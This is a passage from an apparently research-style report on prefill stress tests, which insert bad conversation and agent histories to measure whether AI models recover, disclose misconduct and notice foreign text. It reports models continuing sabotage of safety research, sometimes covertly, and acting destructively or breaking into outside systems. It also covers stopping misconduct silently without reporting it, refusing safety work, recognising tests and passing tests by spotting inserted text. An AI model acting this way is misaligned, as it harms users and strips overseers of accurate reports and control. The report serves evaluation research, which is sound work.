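These figures are also not recovery rates. Let $f$ be the chance that a safe reply is followed by an unsafe one, and $r$ the chance that an unsafe reply is followed by a safe one. If $s_t$ is the share of safe replies at one turn, the share at the model's next turn is

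$$s_{t+1} = s_t(1-f) + (1-s_t)\,r$$

and if $f$ and $r$ stay constant, it settles at $s = r/(r+f)$. GPT-OSS-20B's 28% would fit a model with $r = 28\%$ and $f = 72\%$, which goes back and forth and leaves an unsafe stretch after three or four replies on average. It would fit equally well with $r = 7\%$ and $f = 18\%$, where an unsafe stretch lasts about 14 replies. Only $r$ measures recovery, and it differs fourfold between the two. Salmani and Lewis labeled every reply, so they could calculate it from the data they already have. They recommend that future tests measure recovery after partial compliance.

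### Does recovery from an inserted history predict recovery from a self-made one?

If models' recovery rates on inserted and self-made histories rose and fell together, testers could use the cheaper prefill test with some confidence. The experiments by Shnaidman and by Salmani and Lewis can't show whether they do, because the tested models wrote their own replies in both.

In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) varied which model wrote the inserted replies in a test of ordinary chat quality. They gave six versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B the same conversations, once with earlier replies by GPT-4 and once with replies by the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. No score changed by more than about two points. The ranking stayed the same on one of the two measures, and on the other the top two versions swapped places by a fraction of a point.

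That is mildly encouraging, but the histories were harmless and each new request made sense without them, so the models could ignore what came before. Graf and colleagues also never used the tested model's own replies, which would contain its typical mistakes in its own style. The model may also recognize inserted text as foreign and therefore disregard it. Wang and colleagues point out that a misaligned model could pass a prefill test by telling inserted misconduct apart from misconduct it began itself.

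A crossed experiment would measure the difference. The tester lets models A and B hold live conversations, saves those in which each went wrong, cuts them at comparable points, and gives both sets to both models. With $R_A(h_B)$ as the rate at which A recovers from B's histories, and so on, the effect of facing one's own history is

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\bigl(R_A(h_A) - R_A(h_B)\bigr) + \bigl(R_B(h_B) - R_B(h_A)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

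Suppose A recovers from 40% of its own histories and 60% of B's, while B recovers from 50% of each. Then $\delta$ is −10 points. If A's histories are harder than B's by some fixed amount, that difference cancels, because each set counts once as a model's own and once as the other model's. A value near zero for many pairs of models would be good evidence that inserted histories are a fair substitute. Open-weight models would be easiest to start with, because the tester can return each model's private reasoning to it along with its replies.

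### Training models to recover

Developers have also begun to put bad beginnings into the training data. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes RECAP, a method that inserts the opening of a flawed line of reasoning into some training examples. The inserted reasoning favours helping when the request is harmful and refusing when it is harmless. The model has to correct the reasoning in both cases, which should keep it from learning to always refuse. The paper reports that this ability carries over to ordinary requests with no inserted reasoning. However, RECAP trains the model to correct its reasoning within one reply, and a model trained this way may still follow twenty earlier messages of bad advice.

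The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training for another language model, Beam, that comes closer to the situation in a prefill stress test. The training data includes conversations in which earlier turns break the safety policy, and in the last turn the model recovers and refuses further harmful requests. All safety examples together made up 1.6% of the data at that stage of training. Refusing the next request would not be enough for a distressed user, because the model would also have to take back its earlier advice.

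In their chat-quality experiments, Graf and colleagues added 10,000 artificial multi-turn conversations to Olmo's training and compared the model's replies late in a conversation with its own replies to the same requests asked alone. The late replies won 30.1% of these comparisons before the extra training and 41.9% after it. When the team cut every added conversation down to its first exchange, the late replies still won 40.2%, so most of the gain on this measure came from adding chat data, whether or not it had multiple turns. To show that training on bad beginnings improves recovery, a developer would similarly need to compare the model with a copy trained on the same final replies with the bad beginnings removed.

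## Whether models notice that the earlier replies are not theirs

Anthropic's explanation of why recovery is hard depends on the model mistaking the inserted replies for its own and trying to stay consistent with them. A model that notices that someone else wrote them has no earlier position to maintain, and it may also suspect that it is being tested.

Wang and colleagues checked this assumption by asking models directly. When they inserted a complete earlier reply, the setup closest to a prefill stress test, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted it as its own about nine times in ten. But the rate depends heavily on who wrote the text and how the question is worded, and a model can return to its usual behavior without ever saying that the text isn't its own.

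### Testing with harmless preferences

A model that refuses to continue a fraud may have noticed that the earlier replies aren't its own, or it may object to fraud. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues used questions with nothing to object to, such as whether the model would rather knit a scarf or fold origami.

OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 3,000 of these questions, and 1,527 remained after the team removed duplicates. GPT-5 then rephrased each one in seven ways that pressed for a choice. A question stayed in a model's set only if the model picked the same option all seven times. A model choosing at random would do so on about 24 of the 1,527 questions. Opus 4.5 did so on 652, so its choices on those questions are stable enough to measure departures from them.

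The team then inserted text that argued for one of the two options, sometimes the model's usual choice and sometimes the other. The text was a complete earlier reply, the start of an answer, or the start of a line of reasoning that broke off mid-sentence. Outsiders can't write into the private reasoning of closed models such as Claude, so for those models the team put the inserted reasoning in the visible reply, between tags that marked it as thinking.

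After the tested model continued, GPT-5 judged whether its final answer had moved away from the inserted position. The team then told the model that its earlier content might include text from a "prefill attack" and asked whether it did. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

Eight models qualified by accepting unfinished replies and having enough stable preferences: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, and the open models Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3. Later Claude models were all excluded because they don't accept unfinished replies, so the results may understate what current Claude models can notice.

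### What the models detected

When inserted text opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 flagged the text as not its own in 34% of cases where it began the model's reasoning, 35% where it began an answer, and 9% where it was a complete earlier reply. The model never flagged text it had written itself.

Wang and colleagues mostly report balanced accuracy, which combines the detection rate $d$ with the false-positive rate $f$:

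$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(d + (1-f)\bigr)$$

A model that always answers "me" gets 50%. Opus 4.5 gets 54.5% on complete replies, with $d = 9\%$ and $f = 0$. It rarely said that a reply was not its own, but it was right every time it did, so its score near 50% doesn't mean it was guessing.

Sonnet 4.5 detected far more, 89% of the reasoning openings and 66% of the answer openings, with false positive rates of 4% or less. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 almost never flagged anything as foreign. These figures don't strictly rank the models, because each answered its own set of questions.

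Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted the explanations that Opus 4.5 gave for 2,322 detections. For inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5 cited an odd structure in 97% of its explanations, mostly the visible thinking tags, which it rarely produces for casual questions. The 34% detection rate for inserted reasoning is therefore due in large part to how the team had to insert the text. For complete earlier replies, Opus 4.5 cited the writing style in 68.5% of its explanations and a contradiction in 50.2%, typically between the inserted answer and the one it had just given.

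The contradictions make it unclear whether detection or reversion came first. The team asked its question after the model had replied, so in some cases Opus 4.5 may have changed its answer and then inferred from the change that the earlier one wasn't its own. In those cases, detection couldn't have caused the reversion.

### Calling the text foreign and returning to the usual answer

Detection and reversion often came apart. The table shows Opus 4.5's results when the inserted text opposed its preference.

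| Inserted text | Called it foreign | Called it foreign but kept the inserted answer | Reverted but claimed the text as its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of an answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

With complete replies, Opus 4.5 reverted in 33% of cases, including about 5% in which it also detected the inserted text. In about six of every seven reversions, it still said that the earlier reply was its own. In one example, the inserted reply expressed a preference for an open-plan office. When asked for a final answer, Opus 4.5 chose a private nook and explained that its first answer had leaned toward "what sounds good socially".

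When the inserted text was the opening of an answer, models more often recognized it but followed it anyway. Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of cases, perhaps because it was already in the middle of the sentence. Across all eight models and every type of insertion, the correlation between balanced accuracy and reversion was only 0.08.

The tested model itself had written the insertions behind these figures, on instruction. Wang and colleagues had four other models reword them while keeping the argument the same. Rewording multiplied the odds of detection (the chance of detection divided by the chance of no detection) by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5, but Gemini 3 Flash showed no effect. Once the team accounted for which option the text favored, rewording had essentially no effect on whether models reverted.

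When the inserted text argued against the model's usual choice, the odds of reversion were 32 times as high for Opus 4.5 and at least 6.5 times as high for every other model, but Opus 4.5's odds of detection were only 1.7 times as high. Part of the effect on reversion follows from how it is defined, because a model that ignores the inserted text gives its usual answer, and that counts as reversion only if the text argued for the other option. There is stronger evidence that detection and reversion are separate in the effect of style, since a change of style made the Claude models much more suspicious without making them revert more.

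Opus 4.5's 9% detection rate is probably too low for most prefill stress tests, because another model wrote the earlier replies in those tests. If the effect of rewording applied equally to complete earlier replies, the rate would rise to about 30%. This is a rough extrapolation, because the measured effect is an average over all three kinds of insertion.

Wang and colleagues also tried 331 more serious questions, on topics such as power-seeking and everyday morality. With inserted reasoning, Opus 4.5's reversion rate rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. Among 493 replies in which it reverted, it almost never disowned the inserted text. For example, after an inserted reply condemned waking a niece for school, Opus 4.5 said that waking her was fine and that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

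These questions are closer to a harmful conversation than a choice between scarves and origami is. The models' answers suggest that a model can abandon a bad position because it disagrees with that position, while still treating it as its own mistake.

### How the wording of the question changes the rate

The standard question mentions a prefill attack and requires an immediate answer. Wang and colleagues tried three alternatives on Opus 4.5. The first only asked whether the model had written "every word" of its previous turns. The second kept the standard wording but let the model reason before answering. The third explained how insertion works and listed signs to look for, such as an unfamiliar voice or an unlikely conclusion.

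The plain question lowered balanced accuracy for every type of insertion. The other two raised it. For complete replies that opposed the model's preference, accuracy was near chance with the standard question and between 69% and 72% with the two richer ones. If false positives stayed at zero, a balanced accuracy of 70% would mean a detection rate of

$$d = 2 \times 0.70 - 1 = 40\%$$

So the same model could be said to recognize 9% or about 40% of the same kind of reply, depending on how it is asked. The higher figure better estimates what the model can work out when prompted, but it may be a worse guide to what influences an ordinary reply, since users don't explain prefill attacks mid-conversation.

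*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) examined replies in which an inserted opening had led ten open models to go against their usual safety behavior. On average, the models still described 25.3% of these replies as intended. Asking about tampering instead of intention gave quite different results.

Warning a model in advance also changes its behavior. When Wang and colleagues added a system prompt saying that some assistant content might have been inserted, Opus 4.5's detection rate rose by 24 to 28 points and its reversion rate by 17 to 45 points. But it also abandoned its answer in 12% of conversations where the earlier reply was complete and untouched, up from 1%. Tests that include such a warning therefore measure a more suspicious model than the one people use.

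### When nobody asks

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations from two public collections and replaced one assistant reply in each, usually with text by another model. They asked 14 models to rate how likely the reply was to have come from a different source. Claude Opus 4.6 rated a replaced reply higher than an original one about 80% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Claude 3.5 Haiku was near chance at 52%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini scored 34%, so it usually gave the replaced reply the lower rating.

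When the team only asked the models to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of each model's replies mentioned tampering. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the team had inserted a reply about LangChain, a programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4 reported 100% confidence that this reply had been inserted when the team asked about it, but when asked to continue, it returned to the original subject without mentioning the reply.

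In an earlier post on the same question, *Prefill awareness*, Africa, Souly and colleagues also found that models' ability to notice replies they had not written was inconsistent and shallow, and that it rarely appeared without prompting.

The 80% measures how well Opus 4.6 can spot one reply that doesn't match the others, not whether it recognizes its own writing, because it wrote none of the assistant's replies in these conversations. If a single older model wrote all of the replies, as in many of the conversations that users share with Anthropic, there may be no mismatched reply to spot.

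A model that doesn't mention foreign text may still respond to it differently than to its own, and evidence from models' internal workings suggests that some do.

### Reactions to foreign text that a model doesn't report

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how certain models are about the next word while they read their own text and other models' text. Their measure is entropy, calculated from the probability $p_v$ that the model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of one):

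$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Entropy is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely.

Five open models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, answered the same 20 questions, such as how airplanes stay in the sky. Each model then read all five sets of answers, presented as the assistant's replies. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. Because this held for all five models, it can't be explained just by one model writing unusually predictable text.

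A model's special response to its own text comes from post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a general text predictor into an assistant. G. and Lindsey tested published versions of OLMo-3 32B, an open model, from each stage of training. Before post-training, the model showed no special response to its own text. After training on example replies, it showed one only when the text appeared in the assistant's turn. After training on people's preferences between pairs of replies, the effect also appeared outside the assistant's turn. Across model sizes, the effect was essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion.

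A model that is less certain after text it didn't write might depart from that text more easily. G. and Lindsey didn't test this. If it's true, a model could recover more easily from an inserted history than from one it wrote itself, even when it doesn't notice the insertion. Asking the model who wrote the earlier replies wouldn't reveal this effect.

Another experiment tested whether Llama-3.1-70B could explicitly identify inserted openings. The system prompt told the model that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. The model had to answer a question and then give a verdict on whether the opening was its own. In one case, the user asked it to think of a food, and the inserted opening was "Haggis is". In the five subject areas where short openings reliably triggered detection, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" ranged from 0.56 to 0.99.

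As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each word and uses them later. G. and Lindsey replaced the stored results for the open-ended request with those for a request to describe haggis. The text of the answer stayed the same, but the probability of "prefilled" dropped below 0.01 in four of the five areas and to 0.16 in the other. The same swap also made the model label answers it had generated itself as not its own. This suggests that the model judges whether an answer is its own by comparing it with what it had been about to produce.

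The swap worked even when made after the model had finished its answer, just before it began to judge. G. and Lindsey also found that the part of the swap related to entropy and surprise didn't change the verdict. So the model's explicit report and its implicit response to unfamiliar text seem to use different mechanisms, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that detection and reversion are separate.

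If newer models judge complete earlier replies in the same way, a well-behaved model would more easily spot a harmful history, since it would have intended to say something quite different. This is still a guess, because G. and Lindsey tested only openings of the current answer, on simple questions and with models well behind the leading ones.

### What recognition could do to a recovery score

Suppose a model recognizes a share $a$ of the inserted histories. If it recovers from a share $R_a$ of those and a share $R_0$ of the rest, its measured score is

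$$R = a\,R_a + (1-a)\,R_0$$

For an illustration, take the 91% that Opus 4.5 scored on the self-harm conversations. If it recognized 35% of the histories and recovered from every one of those, its recovery rate among the rest would be

$$R_0 = \frac{0.91 - 0.35}{0.65} \approx 86\%$$

The failure rate among unrecognized histories would then be about 14% instead of 9%. If the model had drifted into those conversations by itself, there would have been no replies from another author to recognize, so the 86% recovery rate might better predict its behavior.

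The 35% comes from a different task, in which Opus 4.5 was shown the opening of an answer about an everyday preference and asked whether the text was its own. Nobody has published the corresponding figure for the self-harm conversations. Using the 9% for complete earlier replies would give a result of 90%, which is barely a correction, while using 60% would give about 78%.

For any given share of recognized histories, assuming that the model recovered from all of them gives the lowest possible recovery rate for the rest. The preference experiments suggest that this assumption is too pessimistic, because Opus 4.5 often kept the inserted answer after detecting it. It might also have recovered from many recognized histories even if it hadn't recognized them. And if the most blatant conversations are the easiest both to recognize and to correct, the remaining ones are harder, so their lower recovery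 rate is weak evidence about the effect of recognition.

Noticing that the earlier replies are not its own could distort comparisons between models more than any single model's score. Suppose an old model never notices and recovers in 80% of conversations. A new model notices in half of them, recovers in all of those, and recovers in 80% of the rest. The new model scores 90%, although it does no better than the old one when it takes the replies for its own. These numbers are invented, but in the experiment with replaced replies, the Claude models ranged from near chance for 3.5 Haiku to well above chance for Opus 4.6. Some of the improvement in recovery scores across generations could come from newer models being better at noticing.

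### Does the reason for recovery matter?

One can object that a model passes a prefill stress test if it returns to good behavior, whatever the reason. A person in a crisis needs the right reply, however the model arrived at it.

This objection holds when a new model takes over an old model's conversation, because the new model could also recognize in actual use that the earlier replies are not its own. Removing the cue that reveals this would make the test less realistic.

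If a model scores well because it recognizes that the earlier replies were inserted, developers can't use the score to predict whether it would stop after drifting off course by itself. After such a drift, the replies would be its own, so recognition couldn't help unless the model mistook them for someone else's. In their agent experiments, Wang and colleagues list recognizing the insertion and recognizing the test as rival explanations for a good score.

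The reason a model gives for refusing can also affect the user directly. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the earlier assistant replies contained boasts about committing fraud. Opus 4.5 refused to continue and replied that they were "not things I would actually say". That answer is reasonable when the transcript is absurd, but someone whose chatbot has told him for weeks to avoid his family can scroll up and read the messages. If the model denies having written them, he may feel deceived and keep following the advice.

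### Reducing and measuring recognition

A tester can write the history in the tested model's own style. Wang and colleagues showed each model five of its ordinary answers, then had it write new insertions. Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0%, and from 9% to 0%. Sonnet 4.5's rate for inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Reversion also fell, but by less. This drop could mean that recognition had caused some of the reversions, or that the new text was more persuasive.

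For a real conversation, the tester could have the assistant's replies reworded while keeping their advice, but the rewording can itself make the replies more suspicious. In the experiment with replaced replies, several models found paraphrases and imitations slightly more suspicious than ordinary text by another model. Rewording the history for each model also means that the models are no longer tested on the same conversation.

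It's therefore better to run both versions on the same model. If detection falls from 35% to nearly zero and recovery only from 91% to 90%, recognition can't explain much of the score. If recovery instead falls to 75%, recognition may explain a lot, unless the rewording also made the bad advice more convincing.

The tester should ask about authorship in a separate copy of the conversation that ends before the new reply. That way the question can't influence the reply, and the model can't use its own change of course as a clue. Asking the same question about replies the model did write gives the false-positive rate. Some of those replies should contain real mistakes, because a model might disown any reply it now disagrees with. Another control is to include harmless replies by whoever wrote the harmful ones. If the model accepts those as its own and rejects only the harmful ones, it's probably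 judging the content.

Wang and colleagues recommend reporting detection and reversion separately. For a recovery test, reporting how they overlap would help even more. The table shows two invented sets of results for 200 histories, of which the model recognized 70.

| | Recovered when recognized | Recovered when not recognized | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 64 of 70 (91%) | 118 of 130 (91%) | 91% |
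| Model B | 70 of 70 (100%) | 112 of 130 (86%) | 91% |

The two models have the same score and the same detection rate, so they would look identical if only those numbers were published. They differ in how detection and failure overlap. Recognizing that the earlier replies were not its own made no visible difference for Model A, while all of Model B's failures came from histories it mistook for its own. Model B is therefore the one to retest with histories in its own style.

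## Agent tasks continued from a bad start

An agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It runs commands, edits files or sends emails, reads the results and decides what to do next, sometimes for hundreds of steps. A tester can insert a history into an agent's task, mostly a record of actions and tool results, in which misconduct is already under way. The tester then checks whether the model continues the misconduct, stops it or reports it.

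In an invented example, a company asks an agent to free up space on a full server. In the inserted record, the agent deletes a folder of customer backups that nobody had mentioned and reports that it removed only temporary files. A second backup folder is next on its list. If the tested model skips that folder and frees up space elsewhere, it has stopped the misconduct, but the company still believes it has all its backups.

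### Disclosure and repair

Unlike a chatbot, which can withdraw bad advice before the user acts on it, an agent has already acted, so its recovery includes telling the user what happened and repairing what it can. Delay can make repair harder, for example if the only surviving backup is due for automatic deletion that night. But an agent that restores lost files through an administrator account nobody authorized it to use commits a second violation, so sometimes it should just stop, report and wait.

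Irreversible damage also changes how much a good recovery rate is worth. Let $d$ be the probability that an agent drifts into misconduct and $r$ the probability that it then recovers. Let $H_0$ be the harm that nobody can undo by that point, and $H_1$ the further harm if the agent continues. The expected harm per task is

$$E = d\,\bigl[H_0 + (1-r)\,H_1\bigr]$$

In the invented example from the start of this report, model A drifts in 2% of cases and recovers from 90% of those, while model B drifts in 0.5% and recovers from 40%. If $H_0 = 0$, A is safer. B becomes safer once $H_0$ exceeds a fifteenth of $H_1$, and if $H_0 = H_1$, A does 2.75 times as much harm as B.

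### Misalignment-continuation evaluations

Wang and colleagues used 500 artificial records in which an agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the records, and an automated process revised them until Claude Sonnet 4 judged them realistic enough. The team cut each record just before a later act of misconduct and had the tested model write a single continuation, with the original tools listed. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the response continued the misconduct and whether it acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong.

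GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76%, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in 58%. Models acknowledged the misconduct much less often. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate, at about 48%, compared with 38% for Haiku 4.5, 17% for Sonnet 4.5, and less than 10% for most models.

At least 54% of Haiku 4.5's responses therefore stopped the misconduct without mentioning it. The grading rules count a response as aligned if it just continues with the user's legitimate task, so the agent that skipped the second backup folder would pass. Anyone who reads only the first score would overestimate how often these models both stop the misconduct and mention it.

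After each continuation, the team asked the model whether it had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of the records, compared with 9% of complete earlier replies in the experiments on harmless preferences. The agent records were written by another model and described blatant misconduct. Opus 4.5 may also have already rejected the earlier actions in its own continuation. Wang and colleagues had no records of comparable misconduct by Opus 4.5, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly deny writing them.

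A misaligned model that behaved well only on inserted records would also have to avoid accidentally reporting its own misconduct, which Wang and colleagues argue would be hard to do consistently.

### Recognizing ordinary agent records

Wang and colleagues used harmless records to measure false alarms. Six models worked on 50 programming problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software issues. They also carried out other agent tasks and held everyday chats, both generated with Petri. The models then judged whether they had written each record. The table shows their balanced accuracy on the basic version of the question (chance is 50%). The scores for Claude models exclude records written by other Claude models.

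| Model | Programming | Other agent tasks | Everyday chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3% | 49.3% | 49.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0% | 66.9% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9% | 52.6% | 49.5% |

Opus 4.5 did well on programming and no better than chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 did the reverse. A tester therefore can't measure recognition on one kind of task and apply the result to another. Wording mattered here too, as Opus 4.6's accuracy on programming rose from 54.3% to 86.3% when the question explained how insertion works and what signs to look for.

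Opus 4.6 also disowned almost every programming record, including most of its own successful ones, so its high rate of disowning is weak evidence of recognition.

GPT-5.2 and the Gemini model were more likely to claim a programming record as their own when the work had succeeded. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown a record of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixing a bug and passing the tests, and claimed to "remember the whole thinking process". This bias could matter a good deal in a recovery test, where the inserted records show things going wrong. A model that tends to disown failures might disown those records regardless of who wrote them.

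### How a hidden tag gave records away

Some of the apparent recognition came from a formatting artifact. The team ran its agent experiments with Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's server assigns an identifier to each message GPT-5.2 writes. Inspect stores this identifier in an internal field, saves it in the log and restores it when someone reloads the log.

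The problem arose when Inspect sent a reloaded record through a connection that converts messages to plain text. Inspect added the internal field to the end of the assistant's message as encoded characters inside a tag. Its viewer doesn't display the tag, so a researcher would see it only in the raw request to the model.

In one record, an agent had sent an email for the user, and Opus 4.5 correctly said that it hadn't written the messages. It pointed to the tag and explained that it "would not insert hidden tracking data" into its replies. This answer was not evidence that the model could recognize its own writing or decisions.

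Wang and colleagues ran the test with and without the tags. On chat records, Opus 4.5's "attribution rate" was 34% with the tags and 10% without. They don't define the rate, but it presumably means the share of records the model disowned. On programming records, the rate was slightly lower with the tags, but the difference is about 4 records out of 47, which could easily be chance.

A rough calculation shows how much a tag like this could distort a score. Suppose a Claude model judges equal numbers of records by GPT-5.2, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with its own, and only GPT-5.2's have the tag. If the model disowns tagged records and claims everything else, it detects a third of the foreign records and makes no false accusations. Its balanced accuracy is

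$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{3} + 1\right) \approx 67\%$$

which looks like moderate self-recognition. Testers can avoid this by reading the raw requests and by saving and reloading the model's own records in the same way as everyone else's. The same precaution applies to recovery tests, since a tag could reveal the insertion even if nobody asks the model about authorship.

### Continuing sabotaged research

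The UK AI Security Institute tests whether a model working as a research agent inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by four leading models. However, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research, and a model that refuses the work can't sabotage it while doing it.

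Because models so rarely start sabotage in these tests, testers also give them records in which it has already begun. Anthropic published results of this kind from an unnamed outside tester in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, and from the UK institute in its July report on Claude Opus 5. The table gives the share of cases in which each model actively continued the sabotage.

| Model | April report | July report |
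|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12% for an early version, 7% for a later one | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not reported | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not reported | 0.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not reported | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not reported | 0.1% (2 of 1,482) |

Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 5 sabotaged any research in the matching clean-start tests, whereas Mythos Preview did so in 12% or 7% of the tests with a bad start. A tester who used only clean starts would have missed this weakness, although according to the April report, a model might never encounter such a record in real use.

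The drop for Mythos Preview from 7% to 1.7% doesn't show that the model improved by that much between the reports. The April figures come from unreleased versions, while the July figure is for the released one. The institute also used new methods to make its July tests more realistic. It is safer to compare models within the July results, where Mythos 5 did far worse than the rest.

In April, when Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its output didn't match its private reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. The tester took this as a sign of covert behavior. Covert sabotage is worse than open sabotage for anyone who relies on an agent's reports, because a person is less likely to notice and repair the damage.

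The July results cover only active continuation. Opus 5 continued the sabotage in 0.1% of cases, but the other 99.9% could include many in which it simply moved on without reporting it. Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 2.8% of the continuation cases, but all the models could reliably distinguish the institute's tests from real use when asked. The institute therefore warns that good results may partly reflect models recognizing the test.

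### Replaying records of real misconduct

To test Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used real programming sessions in which its models had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or stopping other people's jobs. It cut each session just before the destructive act and had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 take the next action. Some sessions came from each of these two models, so each was tested on its own sessions and the other's.

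Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets, but how much less depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used. Both models acted destructively less than half the time, even though every original session had ended in a destructive act. Moore and colleagues saw the same selection effect when they reran GPT-4o on its own worst conversations.

Later in 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. For three of the incidents, Anthropic cut each record off just before a harmful step and had nine models write the next turn. It also built simulated exercises that started from scratch, with an auditing model running the environment. The table gives approximate results for three models that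 hadn't caused any of the incidents.

| Model | Held back on Mythos 5's record | Held back on an internal research model's record | Held back on Opus 4.7's record | Did severe harm in a fresh exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 25% | 48% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% | 82% | 33% |

Opus 5 appears to do perfectly on one record and very badly on another. There are only three records, so a different set could change the ranking. Mythos 5.1 held back far more consistently than Opus 5, but the two models did about equally well in the fresh exercises.

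Anthropic considers the fresh exercises a better guide to a model's own tendencies, because the replays insert another model's actions and cover only one turn. But the exercises are also biased, because the auditing model tries to bring out bad behavior. In addition, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after correctly saying that the environment was simulated.

Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82% of the fresh exercises. It held back in about 23% of replays of its own record, the lowest rate of any model on that record. Opus 4.7 was also the worst model on its own record. Models may be worse at recovering from their own history, but selection could also explain this pattern, because a record only becomes an incident if the model that wrote it went wrong there.

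Selection can also make recovery look more likely than it is, because a single recovery in a real record may be due to chance. Near the end of its record, the internal research model recognized that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the same model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Mythos 5.1 did so about 14% of the time, and the other models almost never did.

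Another experiment measured how quickly an instruction loses its effect. Anthropic added to Mythos 5's record a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came last, 55% when one more turn followed it, and 40% after three more turns. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues because it has already been acting that way. But the turns after the reminder also show an agent ignoring it, which the model may treat as evidence that the reminder doesn't apply. A control with the same number of harmless turns after the reminder would help separate these explanations.

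### Files, tools and a way to stop

An agent can check whether its history is true. In the backup example, the tested model might list the server's folders before doing anything else. If the supposedly deleted backups are still there, that is good evidence that someone made up the record, and the model has nothing to repair.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by grading a single response, so they never had to produce the result of a new action. But a single action can be ambiguous. An agent that looks through the folders may be preparing to delete another one or checking what it has lost. Anthropic had a Claude model invent the tool results in its longer replays, but acknowledges that these can't perfectly reproduce the original environment. For a contained task such as the backup example, a tester could instead run the recorded commands on a disposable server, so that the files match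 the history and the tested model can attempt a real repair.

The task must also allow the model to stop. In one of the four incidents, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command failed because of an error in the test setup. It tried to give up seven more times, and in the meantime it broke into an outside system.

Anthropic replayed the internal research model's task, in which the target had shut down partway through, with added instructions that the model could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. The model quit within four turns every time when replayed from the point where it discovered the shutdown. It quit within ten turns only 40% of the time when replayed from a later point, where it was considering whether the internet was real. A low recovery rate can therefore partly reflect a task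 in which quitting seems to count as failure, so testers should report whether the agent could quit and what the instructions said about quitting.

If a test rewarded every early exit, an agent could pass by giving up at the first difficulty. Anthropic addressed this in a test where a model takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects. It counted destructive actions separately from ineffective responses, which included giving up before looking for a safe alternative. Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of cases and ineffective in another 0.5%.

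That scoring doesn't measure whether the agent tells the user about damage it has done. In its automated audit, Anthropic compared each investigation's score for reckless tool use with its score for deception, and found no undisclosed cases of the most serious destructive behavior by the final Mythos Preview. A continuation test could make a similar comparison for damage in the inserted record, and score separately whether the agent's repairs worked.
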